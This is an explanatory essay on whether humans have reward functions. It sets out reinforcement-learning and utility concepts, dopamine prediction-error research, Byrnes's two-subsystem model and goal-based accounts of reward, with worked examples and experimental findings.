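# Whether humans have reward functions, and what choices can reveal about an agent's objective

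## What it would mean for a person to have a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. The agent's reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each situation or action brings. Engineers write this rule. For chess, it might give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody wrote a reward function for humans, but people also learn by trial and error, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found brain signals that look much like those in these programs. Whether humans have reward functions is therefore an open question, and neuroscientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers answer it differently.

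A related question is whether an observer could infer what a person wants from what the person does. Economists try to do this with purchases and other choices, and computer scientists try to do it with recorded sequences of actions, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they have converged on similar mathematics. One practical use is predicting the effects of a policy that hasn't been tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little over the years, so past data alone could not show what a cut would do. One team of economists inferred what Danish car owners want from how they behave under the existing tax, then computed how they would behave under others.

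A fair amount of the disagreement on both questions is about words, and the words come from two separate fields.

### States, rewards and learned values

A thirsty monkey sits in a laboratory with a screen in front of it and a juice spout at its mouth. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as whether a light is on or whether the spout is full. An *action* is something the monkey can do in that state, such as licking. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. The *reward signal* is the stream of numbers this rule produces, which the agent receives moment by moment and learns from.

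An agent that cared only about the next number would play terrible chess, where every move but the last earns nothing. So the theory has the agent care about a sum. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent as adjusting its policy to increase its *return*, most commonly the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. With γ = 1, it counts in full.

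The agent cannot see its future rewards, so it has to estimate them. Its *learned value* for a state, V(s), is the return it expects from that state onward if it keeps to its policy. (Textbooks call this "value"; the longer name avoids confusion with what a person cares about.) When a chess player gives up a queen to force mate in three, the resulting position brings no reward but has a high learned value. These estimates can be badly wrong.

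### The reward prediction error

How does the agent improve its estimates? In the method that matters most for neuroscience, temporal difference learning, it compares what it expected with what it got, one step at a time. It moves from state s to state s′, receives reward r, and computes the *reward prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error δ is the reward received plus the discounted learned value of the new state, minus the learned value of the old one. The agent then adds a fraction α of this error to its old estimate, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) gives both formulas in this form.

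Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and no further reward follows the juice, so V(s′) = 0. There are three cases to consider.

| What happens | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives and the monkey did not expect it | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives and the monkey fully expected it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The monkey fully expected juice and none arrives | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

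The same drop of juice produces an error of 1 if the monkey didn't expect it and 0 if the monkey fully expected it. As the monkey learns, it moves from the top row to the middle one. With α = 0.5, the learned value of the moment before the juice rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, while the error shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25.

If a light always comes on shortly before the juice, and the monkey cannot tell when the light will come, training moves the error from the juice to the light. The light now takes the monkey from a state with learned value 0 to one with learned value 1, and no juice has arrived yet, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. Older models of conditioning treated each trial as a single unit and could not produce this shift. Bech and colleagues point out that these models also could not explain why, when a tone predicts the light and the light predicts the juice, animals readily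 learn that the tone predicts the juice.

### Where dopamine comes in

Dopamine neurons are cells in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. The relevant ones sit in two neighbouring areas, the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area, and send their fibres mainly to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these cells broadcast δ, based on recordings from monkeys that closely matched the pattern in the table. On this hypothesis, a burst of dopamine signals to the striatum that an outcome was better than expected, and strengthens the connections that were active just beforehand. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably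 in transition to a new paradigm, because many later results fit the original theory poorly.

Even if the hypothesis were exactly right, it would not explain where r comes from. If dopamine carries δ, which is calculated partly from r, then something else in the brain has to supply r. An experiment with juice could find a perfect match between dopamine and δ without revealing what supplies r, or what value r would have for a symphony.

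### Utility functions

Economists and decision theorists start from preferences. A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An *ordinal* utility function records only that order, so it could assign Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally 500, 2 and 1. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam).

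Ordinal utilities only rank options, so averaging them is a mistake. A coin flip between options with utilities 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and one between options with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first flip seems better. But if 5 is the highest utility on the list, changing it to 10 keeps the options in the same order and raises the second flip's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

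A *cardinal* utility function also represents how far apart the options are. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to measure these distances with gambles. We can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff express this, and so do 1, 4 and 5, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures. Because the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, the numbers can't be used to compare one person's utilities with another's.

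A utility function ranks options, whereas a reward function trains a learner. The traveller can have a utility function even if nothing in her head resembles a number, because the function is a description of her preferences. A reward signal has to exist physically and change something. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, but a reward prediction error of zero leaves the agent's estimate unchanged.

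Utility functions and reward functions also attach to different things. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Any utility function for her ranks being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but her reward function may assign vaccination zero or negative reward. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her, the needle is worth −0.5, and the shot cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. The smaller risk is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so vaccination comes out 1 point ahead, even though its only direct reward is the −0.5 from the needle. An observer who concluded that Miriam finds vaccination itself rewarding would be wrong. De Font-Reaulx argues that a cardinal utility function for this kind of agent corresponds to learned value, of which reward is one ingredient.

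Researchers do not always make this distinction. Rawat and Rust, for example, use "reward or utility function" to mean the payoff in a single period. This is harmless for their purposes, because the decision makers in the economic models already know what they want and need no signal to train them. But two people who both say "humans have a reward function" can be making almost entirely different claims.

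### Four things the claim might mean

The weightiest part of the confusion clears up if one separates four claims.

The *training claim* is that when some signal in the brain is high, whatever the person just did becomes more likely in similar circumstances. If "reinforcement learning" means only this, it is close to the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike drew from experiments with cats in puzzle boxes, and few would deny that people learn this way. The claim is more contentious if it requires the signal to be a single number.

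The *fixed-rule claim* adds that an unchanging rule generates the signal. The rule's output may still vary; for example, food can be worth more to a hungry person. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, studies agents that choose their own reward functions, and observes that any such agent can be redescribed as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function by counting its current goal as part of the state. The fixed-rule claim is therefore trivial unless there is a limit on what the rule may take as input, and that limit depends on where the agent ends and its environment begins.

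According to the *maximization claim*, people act to make the sum of the signal as large as they can, given what they know. This claim is about the goal of people's behaviour, unlike the training claim, which is about where that behaviour came from.

The last claim, the *as-if claim*, is that behaviour can be described as though it maximized something. It follows from the maximization claim but implies none of the others, and it could be true of a creature with no reward signal. It can be false of people whose choices are circular, such as those who choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Economists test whether purchases are consistent with it using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). But if the observer may redescribe the options whenever a choice doesn't fit, no choice can count against the claim.

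People most often overlook the gap between being trained by a reward signal and maximizing it. Suppose a woman walks her dog every evening. Her early walks went better than she expected, and the positive prediction errors raised the learned value of going out. A surgeon now offers her an electrode that would hold her reward signal at its maximum for the rest of her life, with nurses to keep her fed. She understands the offer and turns it down. If her behaviour maximized the sum of the signal, she would accept, since no number of walks could add up to as much. Her refusal is still consistent with the signal having trained her. Her prediction errors arose on walks and shaped how she acts towards walks and dogs. She has never had an electrode, so no prediction error has raised the learned value of having one.

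Even if she refuses because the thought of the operation itself sets off a strongly negative signal, as a defender of the maximization claim might reply, she is still not maximizing. She is following the signal of the moment at the expense of its lifetime sum. A better reply is that she might no longer refuse after a week with the device. Bech and colleagues describe experiments in which mice learned to press a lever that stimulated their own dopamine neurons, and some kept pressing even when doing so also shocked their feet. Training can produce an animal that pursues the signal, but it doesn't have to.

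De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, sees the two roles as the central problem. Theorists want reward to be simple enough to provide the brain's update signals and also to be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve, and it is hard to find anything that is both. He gives up on finding one and proposes that reward signals are evidence about a quantity that the mind tries to estimate and pursue, much as the pattern of light on the retina is evidence about how far away a chair is. The woman with the dog can then refuse the electrode for the same reason that she would not trust an optical illusion she had paid for. But learning works only if the evidence is accurate on average. If the real target were healthy eating and the signal tracked sugar, the learned values would stay wrong.

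### Four positions

Four positions on the question recur in the literature.

- The brain has an innate reward function. Steven Byrnes, in *We need a field of reward function design*, locates it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and gives as examples of its contents that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good.
- People generate their rewards from needs and goals, as Gershman's agents do when they pick a goal and then count reaching it as a reward of 1 and everything else as 0.
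- The brain chooses without any common scale of value: Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, consider the possibility that it contains no single currency in which it rates apples against money, even though the activity of many neurons rises and falls with how much a subject seems to want something.
- Utility is only a summary of consistent choices, a view whose starkest version goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and leave mental states out altogether, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that most economists have not followed him that far.

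## The view that the brain has an innate reward function

The core argument for an innate reward function is that experience can pass value from one thing to another, but only if something already has value. A child who likes coins has probably learned to like them because they buy sweets. If the child also learned to like sweets, that liking came from something else the child valued. This chain has to end at something the child valued without learning to, and the genome is the obvious source of that value.

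Evolution could not have rewarded survival and reproduction directly. Such a reward would come far too late, after the animal had died or failed to mate, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Natural selection instead favoured rewards for things that tend to help an animal survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. These rewards differ between species, which would explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

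De Font-Reaulx calls this view nativism and rejects it. He grants that it fits temporal difference learning best, because that kind of learning requires a stable number that responds to identifiable stimuli, and sugar or bodily harm could set such a number. Nativism requires the training claim and the fixed-rule claim but not the maximization claim, which some critics assume it requires.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

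The most detailed version comes from Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) and earlier work, he divides the brain into two subsystems, based on whether they have to learn their contents. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Early in life its outputs are close to random, like those of an untrained neural network. Over the years it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts their results. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits follow a genetic plan, and experience changes them comparatively little.

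Some steering circuits act on the body directly. For example, one makes a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead. This response is innate, so the mouse doesn't have to learn it from encounters with hawks, the first of which might kill it. Other circuits send signals, including reward, to the learning subsystem.

Suppose a hungry toddler tastes ice cream for the first time. In Byrnes's model, taste circuits in the brainstem detect sugar, the hypothalamus detects that the child is short of energy, and innate circuits combine the two signals into a high reward. Dopamine neurons then broadcast a teaching signal, and the striatum raises the learned value of whatever the cortex was representing at the time, such as the tub and the spoon. A week later, seeing the tub is enough to make the child reach for it. The innate part of this process is something like "sugar is good when energy is low",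 and no gene encodes anything about ice cream.

The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing for this, because the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will represent what. For vision it has the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

Information also flows the other way. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, each of which learns to anticipate a particular steering signal. One predicts how good or bad the current thought will be overall, which is similar to learned value. Others predict that the person is about to cry or get goosebumps. A strong enough prediction can trigger the steering response, so a person can shiver just from hearing a spider mentioned.

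### Counting types of neurons

If the genome specifies one part of the brain in detail and leaves the other to learn, the two parts should differ physically, at least in which genes are active in their cells. In 2023 several teams published maps of the whole mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in individual cells, grouped similar cells into types, and located each type in the brain. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, profiled about 7 million cells and sorted the roughly 4 million that passed quality checks into 5,322 clusters. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, compared 12 major regions by how many cell types it took to account for 95% of the mapped spots in each. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus, the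 pons and the medulla. The midbrain, pons and medulla make up the brainstem, so the four most diverse regions are all parts of Byrnes's steering subsystem.

The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but fewer cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes the pattern with a power law, in which the number of types grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. With made-up exponents of 0.1 and 1.2, for example, ten times as many neurons would mean about 26% more types in the learning regions and about 16 times as many in the steering regions.

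They attribute this to the different ways the two subsystems grow. A general-purpose learner gets better by adding copies of the same module, as an artificial neural network does when engineers give it more parameters. This would help explain how the cortex of human ancestors could double in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only 6 million years. Innate behaviours can't share circuits so easily. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while tracking breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to tax software, where every rule and exception needs its own lines of code.

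They then identify the steering subsystem with the organism's reward function, and support this with experiments in which researchers switched on particular cells. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells has produced thirst, air hunger (the urge to breathe), itch, nausea and something like the experience of social isolation. They also cite human patients in whom stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu.

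The counts are good evidence that evolution has put a lot of specialised machinery where Byrnes's model predicts it, but much weaker evidence that this machinery computes reward. Swallowing needs many cell types whether or not it is rewarded, and a count doesn't distinguish cells that coordinate the throat from cells that make food worth seeking. The stimulation experiments are better evidence, but a cell group that produces thirst might simply make the animal drink. To show that the group contributes to a reward function, an experimenter would have to show that its activity also trains the animal, for example that the animal learns to press a lever that turns the cells off. Déjà vu is an odd item on the list, since it is neither a drive nor obviously good or bad. In the case report behind it, the electrode was at the hypothalamus and fornix, and the fornix carries fibres from the hippocampus,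 which is part of the learning subsystem.

In the standard theory, a reward signal is one number at a time. Chen and Macosko instead describe a function with many dimensions, and suppose that the steering subsystem also weighs the competing drives and converts them into a shared "neural currency". A list of cell types can't show whether that conversion happens. Their reading of the atlases also isn't independent support for Byrnes, whom they thank for the idea of the two subsystems, although the cell counts themselves don't depend on his work.

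### Butlin's definition, and three doubts

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, defines a person's reward function, if there is one, as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having certain values for the purpose of learning what else to value. The definition has to include "innate" because learned values also drive learning. If anything that drives learning counted as a reward, the light that predicts a monkey's juice would be one, and so would nearly everything a person has learned to like.

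By this definition, food, sex and some kinds of social interaction have positive values in a normal human reward function, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships don't appear in it, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin calls the innate values a person's most fundamental ones, in the sense that the others develop from them and depend on circumstances. He raises three doubts about whether the definition refers to anything real.

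One question is where the agent stops and its environment starts. In the standard theory, reward reaches the agent from outside, but nothing outside an animal emits reward. Its brain has to infer from a taste or a wound how rewarding the situation is, and then generate the reward signal. Barto therefore treats the reinforcement learning agent as something like a little man inside the head, with the rest of the brain as part of his environment. If that is right, an electrode that produces the signal delivers real reward, but if the agent is the whole animal, the food is what counts and the electrode produces a false signal.

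Butlin is also unsure how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same thing, a life spent in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experiences they like, would be full of reward. That doesn't follow if pleasure is a signal of reward or one kind of reward among several.

The remaining doubt is whether a person has a single reward function, or any at all. Many researchers think that people learn values through several systems at once, and these may not all use the same rewards. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for associative learning. The essay in Asterisk treats this as support for Byrnes, whose model also contains many teaching signals, but it supports Butlin's doubt equally well. Byrnes can answer that one signal in his model, the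 overall verdict on whether a thought is good or bad, serves as the reward, but the fly evidence doesn't show that such a verdict exists. Butlin also mentions that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice altogether, in which case there is no reward function to find.

### Why reward is not what a person wants

Someone who has never taken heroin may work to avoid it, even though her reward function would assign it a very high reward if she took it. As with the woman who refused the electrode, this is because she has never had a positive prediction error from it. Her learned values come from a frightening film, a neighbour's ruined life and the way her friends talk about addicts. If she became addicted, her wants would change completely, but the rule that generates her rewards could stay the same.

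A defender of the maximization claim can answer that heroin also brings withdrawal and poverty, so avoiding it may well maximize lifetime reward. This probably explains much of people's caution, but it doesn't explain caution about the electrode, which causes neither.

Even a perfect readout of someone's reward function would therefore be a poor guide to what they want. Identical twins could share a reward function and still disagree about heroin, religion and where to live, because they have had different experiences. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a mismatch between the reward function and desires that never fully disappears. The reward function exists in the world, while desires attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world. Learning keeps adjusting the desires to fit the rewards, but only for experiences the agent has had.

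De Font-Reaulx objects that if all motivation comes down to expected reward from innate triggers, then science and love are merely means to setting off those triggers. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately seek only their own pleasure. De Font-Reaulx adds that people treat compulsive scrolling as a kind of illness and can resist it on reflection, which would be strange if their goal were the reward signal itself.

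A nativist can reply that the objection confuses the cause of a desire with its object. A father may love his daughter because of thousands of small rewards when she was a baby, without valuing her as a means to more. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why some attachments last. In temporal difference learning, a learned value is a forecast of reward, and it should decline once the rewards stop. Some attachments do fade this way, but others don't, such as a widower's loyalty to his wife's wishes decades after her death. A nativist has to either find rewards that still sustain these attachments or admit that some human motives are not forecasts of reward.

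### Would a high-reward life be a good one?

Butlin's interest in reward functions comes from a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI systems should learn what people value and act on it. People value things in several different ways, so someone has to decide which of these the systems should learn. Butlin proposes that a set of a person's values is a suitable target only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person.

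He judges what is good for someone using a list from philosophers who think that certain things improve a life whether or not the person wants them. The list includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and "perfectionist goods" such as knowledge, achievement and excellence in work or play. He then supposes that a person can get high social rewards only from real friends and family. A high-reward life would then have plenty of food, close relationships and little physical suffering, and would presumably be happy. The perfectionist goods seem most likely to be missing, because a person can have food and company without learning or achieving much.

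Psychologists have long argued that people are motivated to explore, play and master things for their own sake. Some computer scientists explain part of this motivation by supposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also involve gaining knowledge, developing abilities and perhaps achieving things.

This argument depends mostly on the supposition about real friends, which is also its least supported part. On Byrnes's account, the innate circuits respond to rough cues such as faces, voices and eye contact, and a screen can supply all of those. Chen and Macosko list modern products that set off old drives, including refined sugar and social media, and compare the situation with that of caribou. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the herds still migrate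 at the same time of year and miss the food. A person who collected reward in the easiest available way might have a life more like the caribou's than like the one Butlin describes.

### Hunger and puberty

A reward function that keeps changing hardly seems innate. Bread is much more rewarding to a hungry person than to a full one, and after puberty people find some things rewarding that disgusted them as children.

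The usual reply is that the rule stays the same while its inputs change. Tax software calculates different amounts for a pensioner and a student without being rewritten. Chen and Macosko use this comparison for the steering subsystem, whose drives strengthen or weaken in response to triggers such as puberty, body fat and social dominance. They regard these shifts as evolved responses, unlike the changes that experience makes in the cortex. Hunger fits this reply especially well because the body's energy level is an obvious input to the rule.

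But Gershman's agents showed that the fixed-rule claim is trivial unless something limits the rule's inputs. A nativist would have to limit them to variables that the genome lays down in advance. Body fat and sex hormones qualify, but a goal such as finishing a novel does not. If reaching such a goal turned out to produce reward without any link to an innate drive, the reply would fail. Social dominance is an awkward case. The experiment that Chen and Macosko cite for it found that experience changes an innate social behaviour through long-term potentiation in the hypothalamus. This lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons is also a leading explanation of how the cortex and hippocampus store what they learn. The steering subsystem apparently does some learning too, so the boundary between the subsystems is less sharp than the tax software comparison implies.

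### How innate circuits could respond to learned concepts

Social motives are harder to explain. A scientist might feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. If shame involves a negative reward from the steering subsystem, something has to trigger it, but the hypothalamus contains no representation of "scientist" or "mistake". She learned those concepts during her lifetime, and her genes could not have specified in advance which cortical neurons would represent them. Cognitive scientists call this a *symbol grounding problem*. Without a solution, nativism would explain thirst but not most of what people care about day to day.

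Byrnes sketches a solution, starting with the example of fear of spiders. The superior colliculus contains a crude detector for small scuttling things, which also reacts to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still. When it fires, the person becomes tense, and their eyes and attention turn towards the spider. This shift of attention clears out whatever the person was daydreaming about, so a predictor in the amygdala can link the tension to the concept of a spider, which is now active in the cortex, rather than to the daydream. From then on, hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa is enough to make the person tense.

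Byrnes has published an exchange with a critic who thinks this mechanism would create too many associations. Someone who sees a spider land on an old exercise bike in a basement is also looking at the bike, yet few people come away afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes thinks the person does learn faint associations with the bike, the basement and the dim light, each too weak to notice alone. They would add up if the person went back to the same bike in the same basement, and harmless encounters with other bikes would wear them away.

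To explain how the brain responds to other people's feelings, Byrnes adds a step. He supposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that means, roughly, "this is about another person", and that this signal cuts off attention to one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any concept of a feeling that is active in the cortex at that moment therefore describes the other person. If that person looks pleased, the concept of pleasure becomes active, and a predictor that learned from the observer's own pleasure responds to it. The steering subsystem can then use the information that another person is present and that this person feels good.

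The reward then depends on whether the steering subsystem classes Zoe as a friend or an enemy. In simplified form, it is the product *afp*, where *a* is how much the encounter matters, *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and *p* runs from −1 for obvious displeasure to 1 for obvious pleasure. A friend in pain gives a negative reward, which would produce compassion, while an enemy in pain gives a positive reward, (−1) × (−1), which would produce spite. Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with you or calls your name, which is when they are thinking about you. The circuit therefore mostly rewards a friend's being pleased *with you*, and you learn to value that.

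Byrnes argues against the simpler hypothesis that people have innate reactions to particular facial expressions, on the grounds that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

There is little direct evidence for the circuit. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they are on friendly terms with it, as we would expect if the circuit exists. But Byrnes himself points out that there could be a simpler explanation, in which rats find the squeak of a happy companion rewarding. Experiments on mice have found circuits in the hypothalamus that produce something like loneliness, and others that control when mating begins. These experiments support the claim that social drives are located in the steering subsystem, but they don't test the link between those drives and learned concepts.

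Studies of songbirds come closer to testing whether an innate reward function can depend on learned knowledge. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. This teaching signal depends on something the individual bird has learned, as nativism requires. But a stored melody is much simpler than the knowledge that an admired colleague has just noticed a mistake.

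Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his sketch. He is sure of the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly comfortable with the proposal about reading other people's feelings, and regards the specific circuits for compassion and spite as speculative and "oversimplified at best". To look for the signal that marks another person's presence, he suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its fibres go, and studying each destination in turn. According to the essay in Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, proper tests would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years of work.

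## The view that people generate rewards from needs and goals

A program learning to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man receives each change in its score as a number, through a dedicated input. A child playing the same game gets only light from the screen and sound from the speaker, and has to notice the score, know what it means and care about it. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, argue that all animals are in the child's position, because the world gives them sensations and not rewards. They call this problem, which Butlin also raises, the *reward paradox*: reinforcement learning explains how rewards shape behaviour, but it assumes a supply of rewards that the natural world doesn't provide.

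Nativists answer that innate circuits do the conversion. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it explains why someone spends years becoming a lawyer or an evening on a crossword. They propose that the brain generates both kinds of reward by comparing a person's current state with the state they are trying to reach.

### Reward as progress towards a set point

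A *set point* is a level of some need or goal that an organism tries to reach or keep, such as a body temperature of about 37°C. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this idea, in which whatever reduces an unmet need is rewarding. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin later combined it with reinforcement learning. In their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, the animal's internal state is a point on a map with one axis for each need, and the set point is another point on the same map. The reward for an action is the amount by which it shortens the distance *d* between the two:

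r = d(before) − d(after)

Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the set point is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. A unit of water would cut this to √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, for a reward of 0.93. A unit of food would cut it only to √(0² + 3²) = 3.00, for a reward of 0.16. The animal should therefore drink first.

If the animal keeps drinking, the second unit of water brings a reward of 0.82 and the third 0.41. A fourth would overshoot the set point and bring −0.41. The unit of food, worth 0.16 at the start, is worth 1 after the third drink. Economists usually assume that each further unit of a good is worth less than the last, but here this follows from the geometry. The geometry also produces a preference for mixtures. An animal that is 3 units short of both food and water gets 1.41 from one unit of each, but only 1.08 from two units of food.

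These results depend on how the animal measures distance. If it added up its deficits, its distance in the first example would fall from 4 to 3 whether it ate or drank, and it would have no reason to drink first. Juechems and Summerfield leave the measure adjustable. This lets them describe more kinds of behaviour, including an addict's pursuit of one need at the expense of all others, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

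The theory can explain why neuroscientists did well for decades without set points. In a typical experiment, a thirsty monkey works for water and has no other pressing need. With only one deficit, each unit of water brings the monkey one unit closer to its set point, so the reward equals the amount of water. The two theories make different predictions only when the monkey has nearly drunk its fill, and by then it stops working and the researcher ends the session.

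Hull's theory lost favour because animals also seek things they don't need. They keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and they drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield concede that some behaviour comes from liking alone, as when someone who is full takes another bite of dessert. Set points therefore can't be the only source of reward, even for food.

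### From thirst to money and status

Juechems and Summerfield add their own axes for things that people learn to want, such as financial stability, professional status and moral worth. These can behave much like bodily needs. For example, credit card debt grows if a person doesn't repay it, just as thirst grows if they don't drink.

In the standard theory, a school student choosing a career would have to imagine an enormous number of possible lives and pick the one with the most reward. Juechems and Summerfield suppose instead that she first picks a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then does whatever brings her closer to it. Studying for an exam becomes rewarding because it brings her closer to law school. This account better matches how people describe their own choices, but it doesn't explain how she picks the goal.

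Money is an awkward case, since people who get richer often want to be richer still. Juechems and Summerfield point to taxi drivers, who tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. This is good evidence of a daily target but not of a set point for wealth, because a driver with a daily target might never reach a level of savings at which he stopped wanting more.

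Juechems and colleagues tested the theory with a virtual zoo. On each turn, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned no more than 2 of each. Participants gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to which animal the zoo lacked. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, tracked how far a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. People can evidently evaluate a choice by the imbalance it corrects. But participants were paid for balance, so they could have sought it without having any set point of their own for lions.

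### Experiments with arbitrary goals

A harder test for nativism is whether people can learn from an outcome that has no connection to any need. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) tested this with abstract fractal images in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*. Participants learned by trial and error, and success earned them either points or a fractal that the experimenters had just told them was the goal. Although participants saw each fractal only once, they still learned from the fractals, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits.

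The match between fractals and points was imperfect. In one part of the striatum, the prediction error signal for fractals did not reach statistical significance, although a comparison across the whole brain found no difference. People also learned less well from fractals. *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) measured this gap by having people learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. When the goal was a new fractal on every trial, 90 people chose the right key 65% of the time, compared with 79% when they earned points. When one fractal was the goal throughout, another 93 people were right 76% of the time, compared with 79% for points. Participants had to press a separate key whenever they got the goal image and made few mistakes doing so, so forgetting the goal explains little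 of the gap.

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, attribute the gap mainly to working memory, the limited store that holds a phone number while someone dials it. They argue that people must at first keep the goal in mind and compare each outcome with it, which leaves less capacity for learning the task. With practice, people may find a simple rule they can apply without effort, such as "purple images are good".

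In one of their experiments, 54 students worked through blocks of trials that contained one, two, three or four pairs of goal and non-goal images. Only one pair mattered on each trial, and the screen showed that pair in advance. Even so, students learned less well in blocks with more pairs. In another experiment, 51 students saw eight coloured shapes per block, four of which were goals. Sometimes one feature was enough to identify the goals, for example if all of them were filled in. At other times students had to consider colour, shape and fill together. They saw each goal equally often in both conditions, but their accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher when one feature was enough.

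If this account is right, the students built a reward function during the experiment, and doing so took effort. The direct evidence for the last step is weaker. Students who were quicker to recognise goals also learned better, but Molinaro and Collins note that good learners may be quicker because they already expect to succeed.

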